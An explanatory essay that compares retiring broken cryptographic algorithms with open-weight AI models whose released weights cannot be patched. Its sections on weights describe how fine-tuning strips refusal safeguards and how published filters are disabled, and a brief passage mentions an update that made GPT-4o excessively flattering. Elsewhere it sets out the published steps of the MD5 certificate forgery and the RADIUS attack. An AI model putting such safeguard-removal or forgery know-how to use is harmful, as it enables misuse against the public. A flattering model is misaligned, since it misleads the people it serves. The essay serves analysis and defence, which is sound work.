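# Cryptographic agility and released model weights that cannot be patched

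## The two things compared: replaceable algorithms and released weights

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm in a running system without losing security or service. Engineers want this because computers get faster and mathematicians find better attacks, so an algorithm that was secure when it was new may become breakable. Moving a system from one algorithm to another is called migration. In *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe several migrations over the past fifty years. They do not expect the current one, to algorithms that resist quantum computers, to be the last.

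Open-weight AI models raise a related problem. Their developers publish the model itself for anyone to download, often with protections against misuse trained into it. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to defeat such protections. A developer can respond by releasing a better model, but it cannot change the copies that other people already have.

On 23 February 2017, researchers from CWI Amsterdam and Google announced the first practical attack of its kind on SHA-1, an algorithm that websites had long used to prove their identity. Browser makers were already phasing it out. Mozilla had been disabling SHA-1 for a growing share of Firefox users, and the change was to reach all of them the next day, affecting well under 0.1% of web traffic (Mozilla, *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web*, 2017). Chrome was due to take the same step in its release planned for around the end of January (Whalley,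 *SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome*, 2016). According to a comment in Mozilla's bug tracker, some users do not receive such changes until they upgrade to the next version, but nearly all users got the fix without having to understand it.

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish it for download by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report by the British and American government testing bodies. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in their tests, the model's safeguards blocked neither the development of exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) nor offensive cyber operations. The model's offensive capability was modest, but in one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated and deliberately vulnerable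 company network after the testers had given it initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot later published the weights. Before then, it could have retrained the model and replaced the old version on its own servers. It can still release a better version, but people who have downloaded the old one can keep using it.

### Keys, hashes, signatures and what counts as a break

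Encryption uses an algorithm and a key to turn a readable message into ciphertext, which looks random. The algorithm is usually public, but the key is a number that the users keep secret. Anyone with the right key can turn the ciphertext back into the message. An attacker without it should have no faster method than trying keys one after another, which takes longer the longer the key is. The Data Encryption Standard of 1977 had 56-bit keys, which gives 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. Hardware eventually became fast enough to search them all. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, has keys of at least 128 bits, and each added bit doubles the number of possible keys.

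Public-key cryptography, of which RSA is the best-known example, uses pairs of keys. The owner publishes one key and keeps the other private. Security depends on how hard it is to compute the private key from the public one.

A hash function takes an input of any length and, without using a key, returns a short string of fixed length, called the hash, which serves as a fingerprint of the input. SHA-1 returns 160 bits whether the input is a password or a film. To sign a document digitally, the signer computes its hash and applies a private key to the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A web certificate is a signed document in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular website. The browser that checks the certificate is a relying party, the term for whoever checks a signature or accepts a connection, so it can refuse an old algorithm.

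The scheme's weakness is that the signature covers only the document's hash, so if two documents have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

A break is an attack that defeats some property an algorithm was supposed to have, at a lower cost than the design promised. People say "SHA-1 is broken" as if the whole thing had collapsed, but a break concerns one property at a time. Barker and colleagues list three for hash functions:

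- Collision resistance: nobody can find any two different inputs with the same hash.
- Pre-image resistance: given only a hash, nobody can find an input that produces it.
- Second pre-image resistance: given one input, nobody can find a different input with the same hash.

Finding a collision is far easier than finding a pre-image, even for a perfect hash function. An attacker trying to match a given *n*-bit hash succeeds with probability 2^−n on each guess, and so needs about 2^n guesses. An attacker who will accept any collision needs far fewer, because each new input can match any earlier one. After *q* inputs there are roughly q²/2 pairs, each of which matches with probability 2^−n, so a match becomes likely once *q* is near 2^(n/2). For this reason, Barker and colleagues report, the designers of SHA-1 expected 160 bits of pre-image resistance but only 80 bits of collision resistance.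 In 2005 researchers discovered that finding a collision would take fewer than 2^80 operations. That was already a break, although nobody announced an actual collision until 2017.

The older hash function MD5 lost its collision resistance so completely that people used collisions to obtain fraudulent certificates, as DigiCert's *Mozilla Add SHA-1 Security Warnings* recalls, but finding an input for a given MD5 hash remained infeasible. To commit the fraud, an attacker prepares a harmless certificate and a dangerous one with the same hash, asks an authority to sign the harmless one, and copies the signature to the other. This method doesn't help an attacker who has to match somebody else's existing hash. That is no reason to keep using MD5, but it does mean that whether an algorithm is broken depends on what it is used for.

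### Weights, and safeguards inside them

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run and alter the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a larger model with 116.8 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB file, which fits on one high-end graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and a smaller one that runs on systems with as little as 16 GB. The larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours to train, and downloading it takes about an hour and a half at 100 megabits per second.

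An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this is mostly wrong, because the typical release leaves out the training data and the training pipeline. They also describe release as one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never make the model closed again.

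Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than the original training. Someone supplies examples of the desired behaviour, and the training program adjusts the weights to make similar outputs more likely. After a developer uses fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, a stranger can use the same procedure to teach it to stop refusing.

A weight safeguard is a protection against misuse that is built into the weights rather than into software around them. OpenAI gave the gpt-oss models two such safeguards. It filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training data, and it later trained the models to refuse a range of requests. Filtering is meant to keep the model from learning the dangerous material, whereas refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves what it has learned in place. *Deep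 Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a quotation from Jain and colleagues (2023), who describe what fine-tuning typically adds as a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath, so that a little more fine-tuning brings the capabilities back.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also filter the model's inputs and outputs, watch for abuse and close accounts. A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call them trivial to disable, since anyone who holds the weights can run the model without them. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on open-weight models and biological risk, concludes that the safeguard for these models has to be in the weights.

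Tamper resistance is how much effort a weight safeguard withstands from someone who holds and can alter the weights. Removal cost is the resources that person needs to regain the capability the safeguard was meant to deny. Casper and colleagues doubt that any safeguard can be absolute. They write that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the practical aim is to make the work burdensome. Cryptographers also measure security by the effort an attack takes, since a patient enough attacker could in principle try every key. The two fields differ more in what they let the attacker start with than in how they measure security.

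### What the attacker holds

An attacker trying to break an encrypted message usually has the ciphertext and a full public description of the algorithm. In a public-key scheme, the attacker also has the public key. The attacker lacks the secret key, and the scheme is designed so that secrecy depends entirely on those few hundred or few thousand bits, which the legitimate users can guard.

Someone attacking a safeguard built into released weights has a copy of the model. The attacker can read and change any of the weights, run the result, and return to the original file if the change was a mistake. The developer has no logs to inspect and cannot limit the number of attempts.

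Some attackers of cryptographic hardware have nearly as much access as someone who holds released weights. Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn studied such attackers in a paper on smartcards and other security hardware. According to USENIX's *Tamper Resistance*, Kuhn opened his talk on the paper by remarking that cryptographic security usually assumes that attackers cannot get at the secret keys or observe the computations, but that pay-television systems give them plenty of access to the hardware. A bank can keep its security modules in a supervised computer room. *Tamper Resistance* explains that Anderson and Kuhn were most interested in an opponent with unsupervised access to many copies of the equipment, such as television smartcards or the SIM cards in mobile phones. Even that opponent still had to extract a key from inside the chip. A weights file has no such hidden part, because the safeguard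 consists of the same numbers that the holder can already read and edit. The defender is therefore worse off than in the case Anderson and Kuhn worried about.

The two cases also differ in whether the safeguard protects the person who holds the copy or restrains them. Firefox users could switch SHA-1 back on in 2017 by changing a setting, according to the same thread in Mozilla's bug tracker. This did little to undermine the move away from SHA-1, because the users who controlled their copies were also the people being protected, and few people want to be deceived by a forged certificate. A weight safeguard is meant to restrain some of the people who hold the copy, and those people have a reason to remove it.

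Most holders have no such reason. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. Hardware is also an obstacle for the largest models, and Tse and colleagues think the risk from modifying them is concentrated among well-resourced groups. But they also explain that a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the altered model, which people with no skill can then download. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. In cryptographic terms, this resembles a broken algorithm more than a stolen key, because a stolen key exposes only the messages it protects, while anyone can use a published model that has been stripped of its safeguards.

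### Method, deployed system, artifact

The two cases at the beginning make an unfair comparison, because Firefox is a running product under Mozilla's control, while a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 is outside Moonshot's control. If Moonshot had kept the model on its own servers, it could have replaced it much as Mozilla replaced SHA-1. Cryptography also has cases that can't be patched, since no browser update could have changed a recording that someone made of an encrypted conversation in 2016. A fair comparison needs three layers on each side.

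| Layer | Cryptography | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The design of a cipher, hash function or signature scheme | A safeguarding technique, such as refusal training or data filtering |
| Deployed system | A server, browser or device in service | A hosted model that a company runs for its users |
| Artifact already handed over | Ciphertext that someone has recorded | Weights that someone has downloaded |

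Methods improve in both fields. Cryptographers moved from the Data Encryption Standard to the Advanced Encryption Standard. Safeguards for weights started from a much lower level but have also improved. According to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, refusal training fails after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning, while the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 10,000 steps on models of about 7 billion weights. The field is young, and the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) rated technical mitigations for open-weight models as immature overall. Cryptography was once immature too, so immaturity alone is not a lasting difference between the two fields.

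Deployed systems also have an operator who can change them. When outside evaluators found in April 2025 that an update had made OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's own open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote and which the company could not have withdrawn in the same way.

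The boundary between a deployed system and an artifact is not always sharp. Many devices have an RSA key size fixed at manufacture, and Barker and colleagues note that if such a device needs a larger key, the owner has to replace the device. By contrast, a company that downloads an open-weight model and hosts it for customers can install a safer version for all of them in an afternoon. Which category a copy falls into depends on who controls it and whether that party wants the change.

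A fair comparison depends on what recorded ciphertext still protects after its algorithm is broken, and on what the safeguard in downloaded weights still prevents after someone has found out how to remove it. Better methods, or a fast patch to a hosted service, therefore cannot settle the comparison for either side.

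## How a cryptographic algorithm earns confidence

Nobody has proved that any encryption algorithm in everyday use is secure. Cryptographers instead publish the design, state what its security depends on, and invite everyone else to attack it, usually for years. They rate the algorithm by the most efficient attack found so far, so a better attack can suddenly lower its rating. In 2026, the ratings of several algorithms fell after researchers began using language models to search for attacks.

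### Publish the design and keep only the key secret

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. His reason was that an army can replace a captured key the same day, but if it relies on a secret method, it needs a new method as soon as somebody captures the manual.

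Publication also lets outsiders look for flaws before anyone depends on the algorithm. NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) through an open competition. It has used a similar process for post-quantum cryptography, algorithms that run on ordinary computers and are meant to resist attacks by quantum ones. Teams submit full specifications, and rivals try to break the algorithms over several rounds. Attackers can read the specifications too, but cryptographers accept this because otherwise only the owner's staff would have tested the design.

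### What a proof of security proves

The security of a public-key scheme depends on a hardness assumption, the unproved but publicly tested belief that nobody can solve a particular mathematical problem with a feasible amount of computation. For RSA, the problem is closely related to factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a known large number. Designers try to show that no attack on the scheme can succeed if the problem is hard. They do this with a reduction, a procedure that would turn any successful attack into a solution to the problem.

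Michael Rabin gave an early example in 1979. In his encryption scheme the public key is a number *N*, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by *N*. The owner of the primes can take square roots of such remainders and so get the message back. Suppose somebody builds a machine that finds these square roots without the primes. Its owner could use it to factor *N*:

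1. Pick a random number *r*, square it, and keep the remainder after dividing by *N*.
2. Give the machine only that remainder. It returns a number *s* whose square leaves the same remainder.
3. There are normally four such numbers, *r* and −*r* and one other pair. The machine has no way to tell which of them was the starting point, so half the time *s* comes from the other pair.
4. In that case *N* divides (*r* − *s*)(*r* + *s*) but divides neither bracket alone, so *r* − *s* shares exactly one prime with *N*. A quick calculation of the greatest common divisor finds it.

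With *N* = 77 and *r* = 10, the square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The machine might return 45, because 45² = 2025 also leaves 23. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7, which is one of the secret primes.

The argument is valid, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a large enough quantum computer would factor large numbers quickly.

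Rabin's proof also covers only an attacker who sees the public key and some ciphertexts. If the attacker can also get the key's owner to decrypt numbers of the attacker's choosing and show the results, the owner takes the place of the machine, and the attacker can use the four steps to find the primes. The proof therefore also shows how to break the scheme under slightly different conditions. Designers today usually try to prove security against attackers who can request decryptions or signatures.

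A reduction can also be loose. If turning an attack into a solution multiplies the work by 2^20, and the problem takes 2^128 operations to solve, the proof guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes at least 2^108. No reduction covers programming mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's language model Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities caused by coding errors, not by the algorithms, in several major cryptographic libraries.

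AES has no comparable reduction to a famous problem. On his blog Cryptography Engineering, Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green compares designing such ciphers to driving a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. Designers deliberately make the structure messy so that the cipher is quick to apply and hard to untangle. Confidence in AES therefore depends on its record against attacks.

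### Key size and security margin

Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2^n keys of *n* bits. An attacker who can only guess has to try half of them on average and, at worst, all of them. A machine testing a trillion keys a second would try every 56-bit key in 20 hours, but would need about 10^19 years to try every 128-bit key.

AES scrambles each block of data in repeated rounds, ten with a 128-bit key and fourteen with a 256-bit key. The longer key requires 40% more rounds, which the user hardly notices, but it makes the attacker's search 2^128 times longer.

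These figures apply only if the attacker has no better method than guessing. Public-key schemes can always be attacked by faster methods, so their keys are longer. NIST rates a 2048-bit RSA key at about 112 bits of security, meaning that the best known attack with ordinary computers takes roughly as much work as trying 2^112 keys. The security margin is the gap between the work required by the best known attack and the work an attacker can do. Designers choose a key size that leaves some margin for faster computers and better attacks.

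Cryptographers can estimate the security margin of a cipher they can't break by attacking weakened versions of it. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on a version of AES-128 that has seven rounds instead of the full ten. Earlier attacks on this version store intermediate results in a huge table and look for matches, and at one stage they try 256 possible values. The new attack computes a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so it doesn't need to try each one. The fingerprint takes more work to compute, but Anthropic reports that, with other savings, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

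A factor of 800 is less than ten bits. According to Cryptography Engineering, the attack still takes 2^89 cipher operations, and the attacker must first get somebody to encrypt 2^105 chosen blocks under the secret key. At 16 bytes a block, that is about 6 × 10^32 bytes. The full cipher also has three more rounds than the version attacked. Green calls the result a modest improvement on work from 2013, and it gives AES users no reason to change anything.

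### HAWK and SIKE

HAWK is a signature scheme whose appeal was its efficiency. Its designers entered it in a NIST competition for additional post-quantum signatures, which opened in 2022. It had passed two rounds of expert review over two years and reached the third when Anthropic's attack appeared.

HAWK is built on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its security depends on the difficulty of the Lattice Isomorphism Problem, which is to find the transformation that maps one lattice onto another with the same shape but a different description. Earlier researchers had proved that a nontrivial automorphism, a kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice, would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, but they had not settled whether one could be found efficiently in HAWK's lattice. An Anthropic researcher working with Claude Mythos Preview found such an automorphism.

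The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices, and mostly gave the model project-management advice. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one labeled the decisive idea infeasible before another made it work. Anthropic estimates that the whole effort, including verification, took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing charges.

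For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers provided for testing attacks, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million. Anthropic released code that carries out the attack in a few hours. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but Anthropic says the sizes proposed for HAWK are significantly weaker than the designers had suggested. The company describes the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. That slightly overstates the reduction for HAWK-256, where the exponent falls by 41%, although both Anthropic and Green say that doubling the key size would restore the security. Doubling it would also remove most of the efficiency that made HAWK worth considering.

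HAWK's designers withdrew it from the NIST process on 29 July 2026, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. They withdrew it 17 hours after the attack was publicly announced, but they had received the attack in June and had weeks to check it, according to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*. Their decision is better evidence for the attack than Anthropic's own account, because Anthropic sells the model, while the designers had every reason to look for a mistake.

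Green thinks the most worrying thing about the HAWK attack is how ordinary it is. It uses well-known tools that nobody had applied thoroughly enough, rather than fundamentally new mathematics.

SIKE, a post-quantum scheme for agreeing on a secret key, failed more completely. NIST was still considering it in the summer of 2022. Its security depended on the difficulty of finding a secret map between two elliptic curves, but to make the scheme work, each user also had to publish where the map sent certain points. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven used this extra information to recover a key in about an hour on a single ordinary computer.

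Larger keys would in theory have made HAWK secure again, because the work needed to attack it still grows exponentially with key size. For SIKE, that work grows so slowly that a key big enough to be safe would be too big to use. The general problem of finding a map between two curves without the extra points remains unbroken, but SIKE's designers had relied on an easier problem that only looked similar.

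### The lattice papers of November 2026

The HAWK attack doesn't affect ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two other lattice schemes that NIST had already standardised when the attack appeared. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. ML-KEM is already widely used, including in Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

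Both depend on versions of a problem called learning with errors. If someone publishes many sums of the same several hundred secret numbers, each sum with its own known multipliers, anyone can find the secrets with school algebra. But if the publisher adds a small random error to each sum and releases only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, nobody knows an efficient way to find them.

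The multipliers form a large square table. ML-KEM-768, the middle of three sizes, has 768 secret numbers, so a table of unrelated random multipliers would have 589,824 entries. ML-KEM instead builds the table from nine square blocks, each 256 entries wide. One row of each block determines the block's other rows, so 2,304 numbers describe the whole table. Cryptographers call a lattice built this way structured. Its degree is the width of a block (*n* = 256), and its rank is the number of blocks along each side of the table (*k* = 3).

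Designers want the savings because, even with the structure, agreeing on a key with ML-KEM-768 takes 2,272 bytes of communication, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve method (Patton and Schwabe, 2025, *Prepping for post-quantum*). But the structure might also help an attacker. According to the official security analysis of Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice" (quoted on the cr.yp.to blog, 2026). This covered only the attacks known at the time, and nobody had proved that the structure was harmless.

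On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattices and said its unreleased Claude models had found the results. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that does use the structure. For a fixed rank, its running time grows like n^(O(log n)), which cryptographers call quasi-polynomial. If the cost were exactly n^(log₂ n), doubling the degree n from 256 to 512 would raise it from 2^64 to 2^81. For an attack that costs 2^n, the same doubling would raise the cost from 2^256 to 2^512.

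At *n* = 256, the attack would take far more than 2^64 operations, because the exponent also contains constants and grows with the rank. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, several of whom had received the results from Anthropic on 16 November. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Some news reports misreported this figure as 2^1000 quantum bits. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), published by the internet infrastructure company on 1 December, describes running times longer than the life of the galaxy, on quantum computers that don't exist. Previously known attacks are much faster at these sizes, but still far too slow to succeed.

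The new algorithm is faster only asymptotically, once *n* is large enough. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n*, the degree, at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising the rank, as CIRG explains. Raising the rank makes the new attack require much more computation. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve how the algorithm scales with rank.

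The observation in the Kyber analysis still holds at the sizes people use, but no longer holds in general. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and called it "a limited signal" that someone might find weaknesses in future, according to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026). The other three papers raised the company's confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack that regularity. Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available.

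CIRG expects someone to improve the attack in the near future, and says the key question is whether the improvements will reach practical systems. Its main advice is to continue the move to post-quantum cryptography, because anyone who delays will go on relying on older systems that a much smaller quantum computer could break. It also recommends:

- choosing the highest security level that each application can support
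- using hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics
- designing agile systems
- standardising more public-key schemes of diverse design, even if they are less efficient

MeriTalk reports that the British National Cyber Security Centre likewise urged organisations to keep migrating and to build systems that can change algorithms quickly. Ryan recommends that people who already use the standards do nothing for now, because someone who rushes to change keys or algorithms is more likely to lose data through a mistake than through the new attack.

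### Checking attacks that AI finds

The HAWK attack was easy to check because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered a key. No one will ever run the attack on seven-round AES, so checking it meant reading the argument line by line. Claude Mythos Preview took about a week to develop the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

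Green considers this the new bottleneck. He writes in Cryptography Engineering that language models are getting good at producing real results, but are much better at producing misleading ones that look real. He isn't sure how much of the AES speedup would remain if somebody worked out every detail.

One remedy is to write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can check each step. Anthropic did this for the main claims of its lattice papers, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. Green warns that a computer can confirm a proof of the wrong theorem, and that it often takes a human expert to judge whether the formal statement has the intended meaning. Experiments can't settle whether the lattice attack works, because the quantum computers it needs don't exist.

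Claims made by people need the same care. In 2024 a researcher proposed a quantum attack on lattice cryptography, and reviewers quickly found a fatal flaw. *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) recounts the episode as an example of peer review working properly. But a model can produce plausible attacks faster than people can read them, and few people are qualified to review them.

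Failure to find an attack is also hard to interpret. In its first runs on AES, Claude reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". The researcher told it to stop looking for easy results, and the improved attack followed within days. If the researcher had stopped there, AES would have looked slightly stronger than it is.

### How much confidence open scrutiny gives

The events of 2026 support the view that surviving public attack is good evidence of an algorithm's security in proportion to how hard people have tried to break it. This is weaker than the common argument for open review, which holds that an algorithm deserves long-term confidence if it has survived years of public attack, because the number of years is a poor measure of how hard people have tried.

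AES has had more attention than almost any other encryption algorithm, and the new work reduced the operations needed for an attack on a weakened version by a factor of less than 2^10. The Lightweight Encryption Algorithm, a cipher for low-power devices, has had much less. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds took 2^86 operations. Anthropic reports one that finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer, although it has not yet worked out all the details, and the full cipher has not been broken. Less than 60 hours of work with a new tool revealed more about HAWK's security than two years of review had.

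Public-key cryptography depends on a handful of hard problems, and Green thinks too few people have ever worked on them for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain to be found. He includes RSA in this, despite its age. He is less worried about symmetric ciphers such as AES, where two users share the same key, because he doubts that more intelligence alone will break them.

NIST asks for public attacks so that weak candidates fall before anyone depends on them, so these breaks don't mean that the process has failed. Several of the proposals that competed with ML-KEM and ML-DSA also proved insecure during the selection. HAWK and SIKE were both candidates, so their failure was a serious setback for their designers but did not harm ordinary users. The MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of the Review Group, told the American broadcaster NPR that only attempts to break cryptography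 with the best AI models would make people trust it more (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Aaronson was less comfortable. He described "enormous volatility for cryptography" and worried that technology will eventually make the lattice weakness exploitable.

They disagree more about what will follow the result than about the result itself. If the new tools mostly break weak designs and then find little else, the algorithms left unbroken will deserve more confidence than any algorithm has had before. If attacks keep improving, even those algorithms will need replacing sooner than their designers planned. To tell which is happening, cryptographers need to know about the attacks that failed. Chris Peikert, another member of the Review Group, has asked AI companies to publish their unsuccessful attempts, and CIRG wants them to share what they tried,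 which systems withstood it and how much effort they spent on each.

Another limit of open scrutiny is that the best attack may not be public. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to Live Trading News' *Do Not Ignore This*, the agency said it did so because AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use. Neither the agency nor the companies named the systems. In a separate statement, American officials said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, and there is no public evidence that anyone has broken RSA or elliptic-curve encryption. Outsiders can't check either statement, but they can see that companies are acting on them. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others endorsed the government's guidance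 the next day, and Cloudflare (2026) moved its own deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027.

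## How MD5, SHA-1 and RSA were or are being retired

Organisations often keep using an algorithm for years after cryptographers have advised against it. They kept MD5 for so long that attackers forged certificates that computers still accepted. Browser makers dropped SHA-1 just as the first collision appeared. Governments have ordered that RSA be replaced, although nobody has publicly broken it at the key sizes now recommended.

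### MD5

Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's three inventors, published MD5 in 1992. MD5 splits its input into 64-byte blocks and processes them in order. A 128-bit running value starts at a fixed constant, each block changes it, and the final value is the hash.

In 1996 Hans Dobbertin of the German Information Security Agency found two different blocks that give the same result when MD5 processes them from the same starting value. The search took about ten hours on a Pentium PC. The pair was not yet a collision in MD5 itself, because Dobbertin had chosen the starting value, whereas MD5 always begins from its own constant. In *The Status of MD5 After a Recent Attack* (1996), he still advised against putting MD5 into future signature products, but it remained in wide use.

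Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues presented real MD5 collisions in August 2004, at the Crypto conference in Santa Barbara. A plain search would need around 2^64 hash computations, but their method took about an hour on an IBM server. They chose small differences between two messages so that the running hash values differed slightly after the first block and matched again after the second.

The colliding messages looked like random data, and it wasn't obvious what harm they could do. But once two files have reached the same running value, anybody can append the same text to both and the hashes stay equal. In 2005 Magnus Daum and Stefan Lucks used this to make two PostScript files with the same hash. One displayed a letter of recommendation and the other an order granting access to secret information. Each file contained both texts and a short program that chose which to display based on the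 random-looking data near the start.

### From a collision to a forged certificate

A certificate can't run a program, so a forger needs something stronger, a chosen-prefix collision. The attacker picks two different openings and computes extra blocks for each that bring both to the same running value. Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published a way to do this for MD5 in 2007. In December 2008 they and four others used it to make a certificate authority of their own, which all the common browsers trusted. Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) describe the method in *MD5 considered harmful today*:

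1. Write the openings of two certificates. One is for an ordinary website that the team owns. The other declares its holder to be a certificate authority, which can vouch for any website.
2. Compute the extra blocks that make the running values equal. This took a day or two, mostly on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles.
3. Hide the blocks. In the website's certificate they form part of the public key, which looks random anyway. In the other they sit in a comment field that browsers ignore.
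4. Give both certificates the same ending, so that their hashes match.
5. Ask a real authority to sign the website's certificate, then copy the signature onto the other one.

The authority fills in the serial number and the validity dates, which both come before the hidden blocks, so the team had to predict both correctly for the two hashes to match. The team chose RapidSSL because it numbered its certificates consecutively and issued each one six seconds after the request. They predicted the serial number RapidSSL would reach by the end of a weekend, and bought extra certificates to move the counter up to it. The fourth attempt succeeded, and the certificates cost $657 in total. As a precaution, the team had given the forgery an expiry date in 2004.

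RapidSSL's owner, VeriSign, stopped signing with MD5 within hours of the announcement. That prevented new forgeries through RapidSSL, but not the use of any that someone might already have made in secret. Only relying parties could block those, by rejecting all MD5 signatures, which Firefox did not do until 2012.

In 2012, researchers discovered that Flame, a spying program found mainly on computers in the Middle East, carried a certificate forged by exploiting MD5. The certificate made Flame's code appear to come from Microsoft, so it could spread across a local network by posing as a Windows update. One of Microsoft's licensing services had still been signing certificates with MD5 more than three years after the RapidSSL forgery. Stevens found traces in the certificate of a chosen-prefix attack that differed from the published ones, so Flame's makers evidently had cryptographers of their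 own. Microsoft revoked the certificates involved on 3 June.

### MD5 in RADIUS

MD5 lasted longer in places where people thought collisions didn't matter. One was RADIUS, a 1990s protocol that routers, company Wi-Fi and other network equipment use to check with a central server whether to admit a user. To prove that a reply is genuine, the server computes an MD5 hash of the reply, a random value from the request and a secret it shares with the device. An attacker without the secret can't compute the hash, so the scheme looked safe.

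But the secret comes last, so if two replies have already reached the same running value, adding the same secret to both leaves their hashes equal, whatever the secret is. Goldberg, Haller and colleagues (2024) turned this into an attack in *RADIUS/UDP Considered Harmful*. An attacker between the device and the server tries to log in with a wrong password. The attacker predicts the server's rejection, computes a chosen-prefix collision between that rejection and an acceptance, and adds the necessary bytes to a field of the request that the server copies into its reply. When the rejection comes back, the attacker replaces it with the acceptance and keeps the hash.

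The computation took three to six minutes, while most devices wait only 30 to 60 seconds for an answer. The researchers expected faster hardware to close that gap. Manufacturers responded by requiring an extra check that still uses MD5, but within HMAC, a construction that these collisions do not defeat. Whether an algorithm is broken depends on how it is used, and engineers had misjudged for decades which kind of use this was.

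### SHA-1

The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed SHA-1, and NIST standardised it in 1995. In February 2005, Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack that could find a collision in about 2^69 operations, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the 2^80 expected from the design. Later that year, they lowered the estimate to 2^63. Nobody had yet carried out a computation of that size against SHA-1, so users had some time to act on the warning.

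In 2006 NIST told US federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical, and by the end of 2010 at the latest. In January 2011 it published rules that relaxed the deadline, deprecating SHA-1 for new signatures until the end of 2013 and disallowing it after that. Agencies could still use SHA-1 to check old signatures and for purposes that don't require collision resistance.

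The public web moved away from SHA-1 later. In October 2015 Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin estimated that a full collision would cost between $75,000 and $120,000 in rented computing. A widely quoted 2012 forecast had put the 2015 cost at about $700,000. When the new estimate appeared, browser makers and certificate authorities were considering a proposal to let authorities issue SHA-1 certificates for another year. The sponsor withdrew the proposal, and the ban on new SHA-1 certificates took effect on 1 January 2016 as planned.

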